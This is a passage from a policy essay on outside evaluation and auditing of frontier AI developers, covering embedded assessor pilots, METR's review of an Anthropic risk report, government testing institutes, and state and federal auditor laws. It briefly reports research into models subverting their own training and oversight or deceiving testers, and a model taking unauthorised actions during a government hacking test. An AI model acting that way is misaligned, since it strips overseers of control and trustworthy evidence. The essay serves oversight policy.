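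Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo, working at OpenAI, will investigate whether models try to subvert their own training and oversight, or those of their successors. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week project in which its staff will work on site, reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Of these projects, Transluce's addresses the problem of self-reported evaluations most directly, because it checks the developer's tests and not only the model.

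Several researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In the virus case, the engineer who remembered the hidden run would probably say nothing under that rule.

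OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Mowshowitz accepts that the work is valuable and the partners credible, but agrees that the terms do not give assessors the same access as employees.

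### A review that disagreed with the developer

In a risk report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. The report had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it. Sample size matters because, even if 20 randomly chosen employees all honestly said that a model could not replace them, as many as 14% of a large workforce could still think that it could (at 95% confidence).

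METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. On Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. If METR had reported only a pass, readers would not have learned of this problem, which could matter a great deal for the next model.

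Besides the public report, METR had material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and a draft of an internal review, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR published both an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, and it recommends that people read the original. A regulator should probably ask for the uncorrected report too, because only that version shows what the developer first thought was good enough.

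Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges also questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

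METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in public despite those ties. But it accepted the company's conclusion, so the review can't show what would happen if METR judged a model too dangerous to use. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors work for the state, and a bank can't remove them.

### Government testers

Government institutes have no clients to please, and they can draw on secret information about weapons and hackers. The two best known, Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, test models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then under a different name, access to major models before and after release. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it was one of the first companies to sign with both institutes.

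OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with both government institutes and three private testing organisations. It gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. That was better than most companies' record in the months after the Bletchley Park summit.

AISI was still testing the newest models in December 2026. It ran its sandbox tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 on a version with the safeguards off, which outsiders could use only with Anthropic's help. But deep testing has its own risks. During AISI's hacking test in July, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

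Under a voluntary agreement, a testing institute has no right to a model the developer wants to withhold. Its work also depends on which government is in power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the Trump administration shifted from its predecessor's focus on AI risks to winning a race with China. An institute can survive such a change, but a regulator elsewhere can't count on receiving its results.

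### California's laws on AI auditors

In September 2026 California became the first state to pass a law on who may call themselves an independent verifier of AI. The law, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and systems. Applicants must describe their methods and staff, and the agency can suspend or remove an IVO for conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity.

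Developers do not have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a clause that says so, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An IVO must send the state a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance, but the law does not require that report to include what its audits found. The agency could therefore learn very little about the models from these reports.

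Early drafts of the bill would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for audits. The first AI version protected a developer from some lawsuits if an approved body had certified its model. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case. These changes removed an incentive to get audited, along with a reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

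According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the companion law AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from selling audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measures whether a model can help make a weapon may not need to register. Registered auditors must not have interests that would impair their judgement, and the state can remove them from the register or refer them to the Attorney General. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars this only during the audit.

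The register will not be expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cited an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version. That is 1% to 2% of SB 53's revenue threshold for a large developer.

In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on September 18, 2026, Newsom moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to May 2027 and the deadline for the register from January 2029 to December 2027. He asked the agency whether the state should require independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that large developers file. He also asked whether IVOs should work inside the laboratories and whether developers should have to report more incidents in which they lose control of a model.

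The recommendations, released on November 18, call for independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set minimum standards for all AI companies, and could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Having the state set the standards would keep private auditors from judging the rules as well as the companies. That could have happened under the order, which had asked about verification against standards that an IVO considered adequate.

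None of these recommendations is law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the Legislature will have to take them up with a new governor. An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required annual outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

### Illinois and Congress

Illinois has gone further than California. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year and give it all the material it reasonably needs. The auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. State officials can see the full report, and the public gets a summary, according to the Assembly Committee on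 Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

In the virus case, an auditor who asked for the logs would find a false count or a hidden run, if the logs were complete. But this audit mainly tests whether the developer followed its own framework. If the developer had set its threshold at 90%, it could have released a dangerous model and still passed the audit.

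In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal law that would have made large developers hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) twice a year. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have licensed the auditors and received their findings. California's SB 813 has no such arrangement. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three newer proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

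| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for a model's unintended harm to third parties |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the bank-style supervision that Amodei had in mind. A government evaluator would not need the developer's permission to stay, and could tell the regulator about a hidden run without waiting for a redacted report. But the draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in early 2027, the evaluators would not arrive until the second half of 2028.

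### Objections to compulsory checks

Industry groups object that every state will write its own rules. TechNet, a trade association, told California's legislators that Ohio and Connecticut were developing similar but separate schemes, and that developers could face conflicting sets of "best practices". SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the agency to follow existing standards where feasible and to accept audits a company has already undergone under similar rules. A single federal standard would be simpler, but none of the three proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws.

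The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the seven-member commission in an earlier draft of SB 813 could judge AI in every field from medicine to finance. Legislators dropped the commission and gave the job to the agency, which must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. In a letter about AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent", without standard procedures or enough resources. METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI each use a team of six. Staffing 15 developers at that level would take 90 people, two and a half times the staff of the EU's evaluation unit in July. Supporters reply that few people will train for a job that no law requires. Both points are reasonable, and together they favour starting with the few most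 advanced developers. Access alone won't make up for a lack of skill. When Anthropic gave METR access, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

Auditors may also depend on the companies they check. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes conflicts of interest as one of the main problems California is grappling with. SB 813 lets an IVO take market-rate fees from the developer it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. A developer can still influence an auditor if it can hire a different one the next year, as factories in Gujarat could.

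Anthropic's policy proposal, quoted by the Assembly committee, suggests using government money or a shared fund to keep evaluators financially independent. Brundage and colleagues would add a nonprofit body to inspect the auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. They would also require cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction.

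Developers worry about security, because anyone with access to a model's weights could steal or leak them. Most checks don't require the weights to leave the developer's premises. METR's team uses Anthropic's own equipment, and OpenAI provides a secure environment on site. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of an audit team, under strict confidentiality rules. An evaluator could still be careless or corrupt, but outsiders can also improve security, as METR did when it found the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring.

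Finally, checks take time. Suppose a developer releases a model every 13 weeks and an outside team needs six weeks with the finished version. Waiting would take up almost half of that interval, and the delay could cost the developer far more than the audit. A team already inside the company could test earlier versions during training and use only the last week or two to confirm the results. A late change to the model could make the earlier results useless, so the team would need the authority to ask for more time. METR and OpenAI's four assessors can say publicly that they needed more time, but they can't stop a release.
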